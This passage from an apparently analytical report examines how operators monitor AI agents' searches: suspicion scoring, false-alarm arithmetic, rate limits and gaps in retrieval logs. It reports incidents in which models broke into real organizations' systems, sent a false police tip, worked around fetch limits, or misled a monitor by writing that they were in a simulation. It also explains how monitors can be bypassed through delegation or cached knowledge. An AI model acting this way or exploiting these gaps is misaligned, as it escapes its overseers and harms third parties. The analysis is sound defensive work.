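1. **Group the requests.** The software collects all the requests that belong to one task. An operator's harness can label them with a session number. A search service has to guess, as Ning and colleagues did with their 14 million requests, and a wrong guess can separate the queries that matter.
2. **Score each query.** The monitor gives every request a suspicion score. This is enough for requests that are alarming in themselves, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent.
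3. **Score the sequence.** After each new request, the monitor rereads the whole session, including the search results if it has them, and scores it again.
4. **Compare it with the task.** The monitor also reads the user's instructions, so that the score reflects whether the task calls for these requests.
5. **Decide.** If the score is below a threshold, the search runs. If it is above, the software blocks the search or refers the session to a person.

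*Back to Basics* (2026) writes the later steps as a formula. The monitor *M* receives the task *x* and some view of the agent's tool calls and their results, *T′*, and returns a score:

*s* = *M*(*x*, *T′*)

A person reviews the session only if *s* is above a threshold, *q*<sub>α</sub>. To set the threshold, the operator first chooses α, the share of harmless sessions it is willing to flag by mistake. With an α of 0.1% and a sample of 10,000 harmless sessions, the operator would pick the score that only ten of them exceed. It fixes the false-alarm rate first because reviewers have limited time, then looks for the monitor that catches the most malicious sessions at that rate.

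The threshold is reliable only if the practice sessions resemble later ones. If the practice sessions came from chemists and the next month's users include many purchasing clerks, the monitor could flag far more than 0.1% of harmless sessions.

### The purchasing questions against the task

The materials-design assistant's three purchasing queries might receive these scores out of ten. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is 7. The last two columns show the score for the session so far under two tasks.

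| Query | Score on its own | Task: design a better sealant | Task: design a better sealant and help get a trial batch bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| how does the city buy goods | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| who approves bridge maintenance purchases | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| city purchasing second signature threshold | 2 | 8 | 3 |

A monitor that scores queries one at a time would let all three through. The sequence looks odd for a task that is only to design a sealant, because that work does not require the name of an approving official. The sequence's score crosses the threshold at the third query, and if the monitor checks the query before the search runs, the operator can still keep the signature limit from the assistant.

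But the user in the example did ask for help with buying, so the questions fit the task. An honest supplier and an order-splitter could describe their task in the same words. Comparing questions with the task can therefore expose an agent that strays from its instructions, but it does little against a user who describes a dishonest task in innocent language.

The comparison also depends on how well the instructions are written. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while it was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting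 forms. A monitor that checked the model's actions against this list might have found no violation.

Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and to give the monitor the same statement (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This is easier for a test with a fixed target than for an assistant that must handle whatever its users need.

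### What monitors catch

Some of the most detailed catch rates come from incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The models had to find hidden text on a practice network that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. A configuration mistake left it connected, and the models broke into real organizations' systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published the results of running three monitors on the records of three of these incidents. None of the monitors was in use when the incidents happened.

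Two of the three monitors work live. Cyber classifiers look for prohibited hacking as a model reads and writes, and the auto-mode classifier from Claude Code, a programming tool, checks each action before it runs. The third monitor reads the record afterward. The table shows the share of the models' turns or actions that each monitor would have flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
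|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Review afterward | About 1% | About 50% | Incident flagged |

The cyber classifiers look best, since one flag is enough to end a session. They would have ended each session within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. A purchasing monitor could do equally well by flagging every session that mentions purchasing, but it would also stop every honest supplier. Because the two live checks flag too much, Anthropic uses neither in its cybersecurity tests.

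The auto-mode classifier's 7% is the most relevant figure for the purchasing example. Anthropic suggests that this run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to block the intended activities of such exercises. The order-splitter's queries are similarly hard to catch because they look like ordinary work on a permitted task.

These percentages are for single actions, but an operator wants to know whether a monitor will catch a session. If a monitor had a 7% chance of flagging each action, independently of the others, it would flag at least one action in a run of 50 about 97% of the time (1 − 0.93⁵⁰), but in a session of three queries only 20% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the 97% figure is optimistic, but long sessions still give a monitor more chances. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, while the three purchasing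 searches in the sample log took 51 seconds.

One flag is enough to catch a dangerous line of inquiry if it alerts a person or ends the session. A check that blocks only the flagged action, as the auto-mode classifier does, would let the other 93% of actions through.

### Should the monitor read the model's reasoning?

The after-the-fact monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

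The internal research model's run had the opposite result. The monitor raised an alarm only because the model had recognized the harm it was causing and written about it. The monitor flagged nothing from the tool calls and results alone.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* restricts its monitors to tool calls and outputs. It argues that training can make a model's written reasoning unreadable, that the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and that future models may not write any. Anthropic's results suggest running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and responding if either run raises an alarm. This would have caught all three incidents, but each additional run also adds false alarms.

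Anthropic also reports that live monitors it built after the incidents reliably catch this behavior. This is good evidence that the monitors would stop a repeat of the same incidents, but weaker evidence that they would stop unfamiliar ones, because the developers already knew what to look for.

### Forty sessions in four million

An operator needs to know a monitor's false-alarm rate as well as its catch rate, because a monitor that flagged every session would catch every dangerous one. The false-alarm rate matters even more when dangerous sessions are rare.

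Suppose a search service handles 4 million agent sessions, about as many as Ning and colleagues reconstructed from roughly half a year of requests. Assume that 40 of the sessions are of concern, and that the monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- **True alerts:** 40 × 95% = 38.
- **False alerts:** 3,999,960 × 0.1% = about 4,000.
- **Share of alerts that are right:** 38 ÷ 4,038 = about 0.9%.

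A reviewer would have to open about 106 alerts to find one real case. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing the full set of alerts would take about 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one full-time employee, which many companies could afford.

The reviewer may still not recognize the real case when it comes up. After a hundred honest purchasing sessions, a dishonest one with the same three queries would look honest too. Anthropic had a similar problem with software that checks its training environments, the practice tasks it trains models on. Reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

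If the service blocked flagged sessions automatically, it would interrupt 4,000 harmless sessions to stop 38 others. That might be reasonable if the 38 involved biological weapons, but probably not if they involved split purchase orders.

A higher catch rate would hardly help, since even a perfect one would add only two true alerts. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000 harmless sessions. Even verifying a rate that low is difficult, because a trial on 100,000 harmless sessions would produce about one false alarm, too few for a reliable estimate.

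### How a narrow domain improves the odds

An operator can improve these odds by limiting an assistant to a specific purpose. On a general service, people ask about signature limits for many good reasons, so the monitor has to infer their purpose. If an assistant may look up only materials science, the monitor only has to detect off-topic questions, which is much easier. Honest users would also have little reason to ask such questions.

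The table compares the general service with three alternatives. In the second row, a narrow domain reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.001%. In the third row, a second monitor rereads every alert from the first monitor and keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. All of these rates are assumptions.

| Setting | Sessions | Of concern | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
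|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General service | 4,000,000 | 40 | 38 | 4,000 | 0.9% |
| Narrow assistants | 4,000,000 | 40 | 38 | 40 | 49% |
| General service, two monitors | 4,000,000 | 40 | 34 | 40 | 46% |
| High-risk tests | 122 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 99% |

The last row applies the original monitor to real counts. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and access to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents acted outside the intended scope. At that rate, even a fairly crude monitor is nearly always right. Rarity is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a public search service than for a laboratory testing powerful agents.

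However, a narrow domain makes the assistant less useful. The bridge-sealant user wanted help with buying as well as chemistry, and would have to take the purchasing questions to a colleague or another assistant. If the operator allows those questions, the monitor can no longer rely on its simple rule. The operator could also split the work between two assistants, each with a narrow domain, so that the chemistry assistant has no access to information about how the city buys things. But the purchasing assistant would still be unable to distinguish honest suppliers from order-splitters.

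Small operators have an advantage even without a strict domain. A company with 20,000 sessions would get about 20 false alerts at the original rate. The share of alerts that are correct would be no higher, but a reviewer who knows the staff and their projects might resolve each alert with a phone call.

The two-monitor row holds only if the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. It is more likely to do so if it has information the first lacked, such as the text the searches returned. Anthropic used two stages when it searched 481 million stored transcripts for further incidents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others as severe. The first stage was not looking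 for bad behavior, so most of the 9.2 million were not false alarms in the usual sense. But no team of people could have read them all, so a search on this scale relies on software for the second stage too.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 give unusually precise evidence on the response condition. They cover what agents did during tests and internal use, not dangerous lines of inquiry, so they show only how quickly an operator notices a problem. Anthropic was in most respects well placed to notice, because it had the transcripts and could read the models' reasoning.

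Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 stored runs of its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. By the next day, Anthropic had found all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It told the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

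The search took about a day, so nearly all of the three-month delay came before it began. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A fourth incident, from January, took longer to find. Anthropic discovered it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The July review had missed a whole set of stored transcripts from runs that also had internet access, because the investigators did not know they should search them.

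Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the model sent it at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, and that Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and stopped the automated testing process that had produced it. The company told the police nine days later, on October 7. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam. The spam marking had kept the tip from investigators long before Anthropic knew about it, but the city still called the delay unacceptable.

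One reason for such delays is that the company did not review every transcript. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but its August statement says that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. A company that reviews a random 5% of its transcripts has a 5% chance of seeing an incident that occurred in a single run. Opus 4.7 attacked the same organization in four separate runs, but a 5% sample would still have only a 19% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴).

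Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several more cases, including some in which models submitted sensitive forms that they should not have submitted or worked around restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The paper states that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

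Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after earlier doing so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. According to Search Engine Journal, the cutoff will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behavior. Anthropic kept the cutoff even though the new measures had blocked every reported case in its tests.

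Blocking web access altogether is the bluntest way to use this chokepoint. Anthropic did so because it could not be sure of noticing a problem in time. As a result, it dropped some public tests and took others offline. The company announced no change to web access in its customer products, and an assistant meant to look things up could not work under the same rule.

Britain's AI Security Institute had no monitor designed to watch its tests live either, but its general monitoring detected unusual network traffic, and the institute declared a security incident. Watching a simple signal can be more useful than keeping a detailed log that nobody reads. Traffic monitoring would not help with the purchasing example, though, because three ordinary searches produce no unusual traffic.

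### Checking before the call or reviewing afterward

After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that checks a model's actions before they run. If the model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The information never reaches the model, so nobody has to work out later what the model did with it.

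A live check can keep up with an agent only if software makes the first decision. A person who needs 15 minutes to review an alert can't review three searches made in 51 seconds unless the agent waits. If each of the 4,000 harmless sessions in the four-million-session example waited 15 minutes, the delays would total about 1,000 hours.

Monitoring at the time of a query also relies on incomplete evidence. When the assistant asks for the signature limit, it has not yet placed an order. A reviewer a few months later may find five orders of $8,000 each, which are much better evidence of the search's purpose than the query was. Review afterward is therefore likely to be more accurate for slow, ambiguous patterns, although it leaves fewer ways to respond.

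The workload differs too, because a live check has to run on every call, whereas an operator can review a sample afterward or limit a full review to its riskiest agents. Reviewing everything afterward is still a large undertaking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could carry out a search of this size.

An operator can also search stored transcripts again once it has a better monitor or knows what to look for, whereas a live check examines each call only once. Zero-retention agreements rule out these repeat searches because the operator can't keep the transcripts.

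Only the live check can wrongly block someone's work, and the harm from a mistake depends on how it blocks. The auto-mode classifier refuses a single action, gives the agent a reason, and lets it try something else. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code prompts the user to approve or reject the action. If the live check worked the same way, an honest supplier's assistant would lose a few seconds, or at worst need the user to confirm that the question is legitimate.

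Such a mild refusal can still work. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, which the classifier also blocked. Ending the whole task at the first flag would be safer against a persistent agent but much more disruptive when the flag is wrong.

An operator could also interfere without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that one safeguard on Anthropic's model Fable 5 silently made some answers less helpful. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be about 1,200 of the 4 million sessions. Critics objected that users expect to be told when a tool won't do what they ask.

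The objection is especially strong for fetched knowledge. If software quietly removed the signature limit from the search results, an honest supplier might send in the wrong form and never learn why the city rejected it. If the software visibly refused instead, the supplier could complain or look up the rule elsewhere, but the order-splitter could do the same.

### What late discovery can still achieve

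Defenders of after-the-fact review can reply that late discovery is far better than none, and the purchasing example supports them. The order-splitter might place the five orders on days 0, 31, 62, 93 and 124 to get around the city's 30-day rule. If the operator took 72 days to notice, as Anthropic did with the police tip, three orders worth $24,000 would have gone through. The city could still stop the other two, reclaim some of the money and check the supplier's earlier sales.

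Anthropic's slow review found old incidents late, but it also led to repairs and faster protection against new ones. The organizations Anthropic reached in July began fixing their systems with its help. Anthropic built new live checks and, according to Anderson, is changing its training to make further misbehavior less likely.

Deterrence is harder to achieve. A purchasing agent who expects an auditor to read the logs may decide not to split an order, but only if the audit is likely and the log identifies a person. A 5% sample is unlikely to deter someone who plans to split an order only once. A model does not fear an audit as an employee does. The nearest equivalent is that its developer retrains it after discovering what it did.

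AI companies can also be deterred. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials said on October 9 they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. But The Next Web points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident. A company that rarely reviews its transcripts will have little to report, so a reporting requirement works best when companies are also required to review their transcripts.

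How much a late discovery helps also depends on what the agent learned. If an agent splits orders to stay under the $10,000 limit, the city can change the limit or start adding up orders over a whole year, which makes the old knowledge lose most of its value. But the location of a bridge's weakest joint stays useful to a saboteur until engineers rebuild the joint, so the operator needs to refuse that kind of search before it runs.

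## Do costs, call budgets and rate limits slow the gathering of knowledge?

Prices, call budgets and rate limits can slow an agent even when all its questions look innocent because, unlike monitoring, they don't require anyone to interpret the queries. But they help only if the agent has to fetch a lot before it learns something dangerous.

### The price of fifty searches

Searching adds fees, token use and waiting time for an agent's operator. If the operator limits searches to reduce these, the agent may give worse answers.

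The fees are small. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* both list web searches at $10 per thousand, so 50 searches cost 50 cents. Anthropic charges no fee when a model fetches a page whose address it already has.

The text can cost far more, because the model rereads it. After each search, the harness runs the model again on everything in the context window, including all the earlier results. If each step adds *t* tokens, the model reads *t* tokens at the first step, 2*t* at the second and 3*t* at the third. Over *N* steps it reads:

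*t* × (1 + 2 + … + *N*) = *t* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2

Suppose each of 50 steps adds 10,000 tokens, or about four average web pages. The agent fetches 500,000 tokens, but because it rereads the earlier ones at every step, it reads 10,000 × 50 × 51 ÷ 2 = 12.75 million in total. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so the reading costs $102. Doubling the number of steps would raise the cost about fourfold, to $404.

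Developers can avoid most of this cost in two ways. One is prompt caching, in which the provider stores its processed version of the text so that the model does not have to process it from scratch at every step. On Fable 5.2, storing new text costs $10 per million tokens and rereading it costs only 20 cents:

- **Storing:** 500,000 tokens × $10 per million = $5.00.
- **Rereading:** 12.25 million tokens × $0.20 per million = $2.45.

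The other way is to trim the context, for example by deleting each result once the model has taken notes on it. The table shows what the 50-search task would cost on four models, including the 50-cent search fee but not the cost of the text the models write.

| Model | Rereading at full price | With caching | Keeping only the latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $102.50 | $7.95 | $4.50 |
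| GPT-6.2 Astra | $102.50 | $10.40 | $4.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $51.50 | $5.45 | $2.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $26.00 | $2.98 | $1.50 |

On Anthropic's cheapest current model, Haiku 5.5, the trimmed version would cost 55 cents, nearly all of it search fees.

Deleting old results need not make a search agent less accurate. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an agent on hard web puzzles. The version that deleted old results answered 24.6% correctly, and the version that kept them answered 24.3%. Deleting them cut the cached tokens per question from 918,000 to 393,000, but the cost fell only from about $1.20 to $1.10 because cached text was already cheap.

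The cost of rereading would have slowed long investigations, but caching and trimming have mostly removed it. It never affected short ones much. At Fable 5.2's full price, the materials-design assistant's three purchasing searches would cost about 51 cents, too little to deter anyone who wants to split a $40,000 order.

OpenAI also charges according to speed. It takes 30% off its token prices for some background work if the customer will wait up to two hours, and 40% off for up to eight hours. Its fast mode costs double the standard rate, and an even faster one costs triple. Delays therefore hurt people with urgent work most, while someone who plans to split an order into purchases spread over four months can easily wait.

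### How operators set limits

An operator can cap the number of searches, the amount of text, the money spent or the time taken. Anthropic's search tool lets developers set a maximum number of searches per turn, and a model that exceeds it gets an error instead of results. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. Developers can also cap the number of tokens from fetched pages that enter the context window.

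Rate limits usually apply to a whole account. For example, Anthropic limits how fast each organization can run searches in large batches of requests, and a customer who wants a higher limit has to contact its sales team.

How well a limit works depends on what it counts. The search tool that Liu and colleagues used accepts several queries in one call, so a cap on calls would let an agent pack many searches into each. Their harness counts every query separately.

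A gateway such as Cloudflare's can limit an operator's requests to a model, but one request may lead to several searches, so a developer who wants to limit searches also has to use the provider's own cap.

Features that save money can also weaken a limit. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let the model write code that runs searches and filters the results before they reach the context window. This saves tokens, but when a turn spans several requests, searches run from code in earlier requests don't count toward the maximum number of searches. Developers can also omit these queries and their results from the response they receive, so they have less to log. In Anthropic's managed agent service, web search is on by default with no maximum.

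### What agents lose under a tight budget

Researchers have measured how well agents work with different budgets, mainly to save money. Liu and colleagues gave agents separate budgets for searching and for reading pages. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web questions, and ran similar tests on customer service and fixing software. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, allowed six models one, two, three or unlimited searches. When a model used up its searches, the harness removed the search tool and the model had to answer with what it had.

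The table shows results from both studies. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from several documents.

| Model | Task | Success rate at each budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowseComp | 10 calls per tool: 10.3%; 30: 10.5%; 50: 12.4%; 100: 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Customer service for a shop | 10 calls: 47.8%; 30: 59.0%; 50: 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixing software | 50 calls: 36.8%; 60: 53.2%; 70: 63.0% |
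| o4-mini | HotpotQA | 1 search: 70.2%; 2: 86.1%; 3: 86.7%; unlimited: 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | HotpotQA | 1 search: 61.0%; 2: 72.0%; 3: 80.5%; unlimited: 77.9% |
| Qwen 3 14B | HotpotQA | 1 search: 48.2%; 2: 68.3%; 3: 69.4%; unlimited: 64.5% |

These models are old by current standards, so the pattern matters more than the scores. A budget greatly reduces performance when it is smaller than the task needs, and has very little effect otherwise. The software agent used about 50 calls on a typical task, so cutting its budget from 70 to 50 made it fail far more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14 searches per BrowseComp question even when allowed 100.

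Extra calls stop helping at different points in different studies. McCleary and Ghawaly found that accuracy rose reliably up to about three searches, and that some models did worse with no limit. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested an agent on questions about large databases of linked facts, and the gains continued up to about 30 calls. The agent ran out of calls before it was ready to answer on 118 of 258 questions when limited to ten, and on 11 when limited to 30. In *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents, models that reason at length kept improving beyond 50 calls.

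Agents can also use a small budget better when they are told how much of it is left. Liu and colleagues added a "budget tracker", a short note after each tool response that states how many searches and page visits remain. The instructions recommend exploring broadly while most of the budget is left and making a single, focused query when little is left. With ten calls per tool and the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of the BrowseComp questions, slightly more than with 100 calls and no tracker. On the software tasks, the tracker raised the success rate at 50 calls from 36.8% to 55.4%.

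This is good for honest users, who lose little under a sensible budget. But if an operator sets a budget by testing today's agent, next year's agent may learn much more within the same limit. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) presents another method for spending a budget well and acknowledges that more efficient search agents could also help people look for harmful information.

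### A ceiling on what an agent can learn

A budget could limit an agent's knowledge if dangerous tasks required much more fetching than ordinary ones, but the purchasing example takes only three searches. Anthropic considers that normal for a single fact, so any cap low enough to prevent the purchase would also make the assistant useless for most other questions.

The number of calls is also a poor measure of how much an agent reads. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, a long page of documentation 25,000, and a research paper in PDF form 125,000. Five fetches could therefore bring in 12,500 tokens if they are average web pages, or 625,000 if they are research papers. A single search can also return many pages. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, searches returned an average of 43 pages per prompt.

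A token cap removes this loophole, but it applies equally to all tokens, whether or not they matter. The sentence "Orders above $10,000 need a second signature" is about a dozen tokens long, so a cap low enough to keep it out would keep out nearly everything else.

A search budget also doesn't limit what the model already knows. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 85.7% with one search and 86.4% with no limit on searches. The difference was probably small in part because the model already knew many of the answers.

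The biggest weakness of a budget for each task is that many agents can share the work. This can even save money, because each agent rereads only its own results. Ten agents could each carry out five of the 50 steps without exceeding a limit of five searches per agent. Each would read 10,000 × 5 × 6 ÷ 2 = 150,000 tokens, for a total of 1.5 million, while one agent doing all 50 steps would read 12.75 million. Without caching, the reading would cost $12 on Fable 5.2 instead of $102, plus a little for combining the findings.

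Agents already work in very large teams. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries a CNN report from October 2026, describes how 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a massive collection of DNA sequences for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Another scientist says the discovery matches his own unpublished work, but that dispute doesn't affect the scale of the search.

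Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the agents examined more than 200,000 enzymes and processed about 210 million tokens. Each agent averaged about 210 enzymes and 221,000 tokens, which is less than half the tokens that the single agent in the 50-search example fetched. An operator who looked at one agent at a time would have seen nothing unusual. If all 950 agents worked the whole time, they did in under a day what would take a single agent more than two years of continuous work.

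The cost would not have stopped many people either. At Fable 5.2's list prices, 210 million tokens cost between $1,680 (all input) and $8,400 (all output). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the model can coordinate hundreds of helper agents, or more than a thousand.

An operator could instead set one limit for the whole team or account. If an account could send a database 1,000 requests a day and each enzyme took one request, examining 200,000 enzymes would take 200 days instead of 21 hours. Such a limit works best against harmful projects that need a lot of material, such as a survey of the weak points of every bridge in a country. A determined user could open more accounts, but each one takes effort and gives the provider another chance to notice.

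The same limit would still allow 333 sets of three purchasing questions a day.

### An alarm for unusual effort

A budget can also serve as an alarm, so that an agent that exceeds it keeps working while a person reviews the case. A false alarm then takes some of the reviewer's time but does not interrupt the task. The operator only needs to count the queries, which intrudes far less on privacy than reading them and is possible even if the operator stores no conversations.

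It is hard to decide how many searches should count as unusual, because models differ in how much they search. In the large log of agents' searches that Ning and colleagues studied, 90% of the sessions with more than one query had ten queries or fewer. That might suggest setting an alarm at 50, but how often it went off would depend on the model. In tests by Liu and colleagues with a limit of 50 searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the limit on 0.8% of BrowseComp questions and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14.2%, about 18 times as often, although both had the same questions and tools.

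Liu and colleagues suggest that Pro searched less because it had more knowledge in its weights. If so, an alarm based on search effort partly measures how little a model knows, and a model that already knows a lot about a dangerous subject would be less likely to set it off.

The number of searches also depends on the harness. Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system that plans its work, checks its answers and tries again while budget remains. With this system, the same Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 87 searches per question instead of 14. An operator who installed such a harness would get many more alarms even if users asked the same questions, and would have to work out a new threshold.

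An effort alarm is therefore most useful for an agent that does the same kind of work every day with the same software. If the materials-design assistant normally makes 5 to 15 searches per task and one day makes 400, the operator should find out why, even though the agent may simply be stuck. The alarm would not detect three purchasing questions, because so few searches would not noticeably raise the count.

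The operator has to add up the searches across a whole team of agents. An operator could easily have noticed the DNA search from the account's total of 210 million tokens in a single day, but not from 950 modest sessions viewed one at a time.

### A delay that gives reviewers time

A rate limit could also slow an agent down enough for a person to keep up. The operator would have to allow only four searches an hour to give a reviewer 15 minutes between them. The assistant would then ask its third purchasing question, about the signature limit, half an hour after the first instead of within a minute.

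At that rate, the 50-search task would take more than 12 hours. It would also cost $3 more than the $7.95 it costs with caching on Fable 5.2. Anthropic's cheaper caching lasts only five minutes, so the agent would need the one-hour kind, which costs $16 per million tokens to store instead of $10. The extra $3 hardly matters, but few users would accept a 12-hour wait for work that agents normally finish in minutes.

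Also, the delay helps only if someone reviews the first two queries in that time. Otherwise, the assistant learns the same facts half an hour later. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to police, and no tolerable rate limit would have delayed the model that long.

It makes more sense to delay only the sessions that a monitor has flagged, and to hold the next search until a person has decided whether to allow it. A blanket rate limit is more useful against bulk collection, where a project that takes 200 days gives even a slow organization time to notice. The limit has to cover the whole account, because if it applied to each agent separately, 50 agents could make all 50 searches at once.

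### The incentive to search less

Costs also change how developers build agents, and some of the changes reduce what a checkpoint can see.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained small models to answer questions with as few searches as possible. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward. One part of the reward equals the share of the search budget that the model has left when it answers correctly:

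reward = (budget − searches used) ÷ budget

With a budget of five searches, a correct answer earns 0.8 after one search and 0.2 after four, while a wrong answer earns nothing. Another part of the reward compares each correct attempt with the correct attempt at the same question that used the fewest searches. The researchers gave these rewards less weight on questions that the model usually got wrong, to avoid discouraging searches it needed.

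On one set of questions, the same model was trained with and without the rewards for economy. The results imply that the rewards cut its searches by 29%, from about 1.54 per question to 1.10. It also answered 37.5% of the questions correctly instead of 34.8%, so a developer would have no commercial reason to reject the rewards.

Some of the reduction in searches probably comes from better queries, which would not harm monitoring and might make the log easier to read. But a correct answer with no search scores the full 1.0, so the training also encourages a model to answer from memory whenever it can. The researchers' measure of efficiency, correct answers per search, has the same bias, because an answer from memory can add a correct answer without adding a search.

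Sun and colleagues describe two methods from 2025, OTC-PO and IKEA, that also use rewards to discourage redundant tool calls. Other developers save money during training by replacing the search engine with a language model that imitates one, so no search service has a record of what the model looked up.

*Seer* (2026) describes an agent, designed to run on a user's own device, that imitates search results while it works. Before the agent searches, a local model predicts what various searches would return. The agent compares these predictions and runs only the searches it selects. The search service never receives the rejected queries, which might have been the most revealing.

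Storing search results has a similar effect. If an operator saves the city's purchasing page and gives the copy to every later agent, the search service and the city see only the first request. The operator can still choose to log each use of the copy. Prompt caching, by contrast, does not hide anything, because the agent still has to fetch the text once.

A developer can go further and train the model on pages that its users often need. If 10,000 tasks each required the three purchasing searches, at 51 cents per task, the lookups would cost $5,100. A model that had learned the rules in training would need none of them. This makes sense only for popular, stable facts. Looking up rare or changing facts is cheaper than retraining, so those facts are the most likely to keep passing through a checkpoint.

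Developers also have reasons to let models search more. The elaborate harness that raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's searches from 14 to 87 per question also nearly doubled its accuracy on BrowseComp, from 12.6% to 24.6%. The cost per question rose from about 10 cents to $1.10, which many customers would pay for a correct answer to a hard question. Prices are also falling. Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, so avoiding a search saves less money. Developers will probably cut searches most on easy, common questions and add them on hard ones.

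A developer who wanted a fuller log could leave the reward for making fewer searches out of training. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, this would have added 0.44 searches per question, or about $4,400 in fees per million questions at current prices. The extra text and the lower accuracy would probably be bigger drawbacks for the developer than the fees.

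## How could an agent learn things without being noticed?

An agent can have information that its operator can't find in the retrieval log, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Saved notes, stored copies of pages and helper agents save time and money, but they also make an agent's requests a less reliable guide to what information it has. The table lists five gaps and the condition for a chokepoint that each one violates.

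| Gap | Condition it defeats | Ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent already has the knowledge in its weights, saved memory or a local copy | Necessity | Training, note-taking, caching |
| One long document answers questions that the agent never asked | Legibility | Fetching whole pages |
| Several sessions, accounts or agents each make a few of the requests | Legibility and response | Delegating work, returning to a task another day |
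| The information arrives through a channel that nobody logs | Passage | Email, uploaded files, error messages |
| The request has an innocent reading | Legibility and response | Most such requests are innocent |

Agents sometimes also get around controls directly. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic found in 2026 that several of its models had worked around limits on some of its fetch tools. But caching, memory and delegation are part of normal operation, so an operator should expect the gaps they cause in any log.

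### Knowledge the agent already has

Developers have to address knowledge in the weights during training. They can filter a subject out, or train the model to look facts up in a database, as Zhao and colleagues did. Users may get worse answers. One lookup model with 355 million parameters correctly completed 58.7% of a set of factual statements, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary model of the same size that received whole Wikipedia articles, although the ordinary model did worse at writing biographies. Even then, general knowledge would probably stay in the weights.

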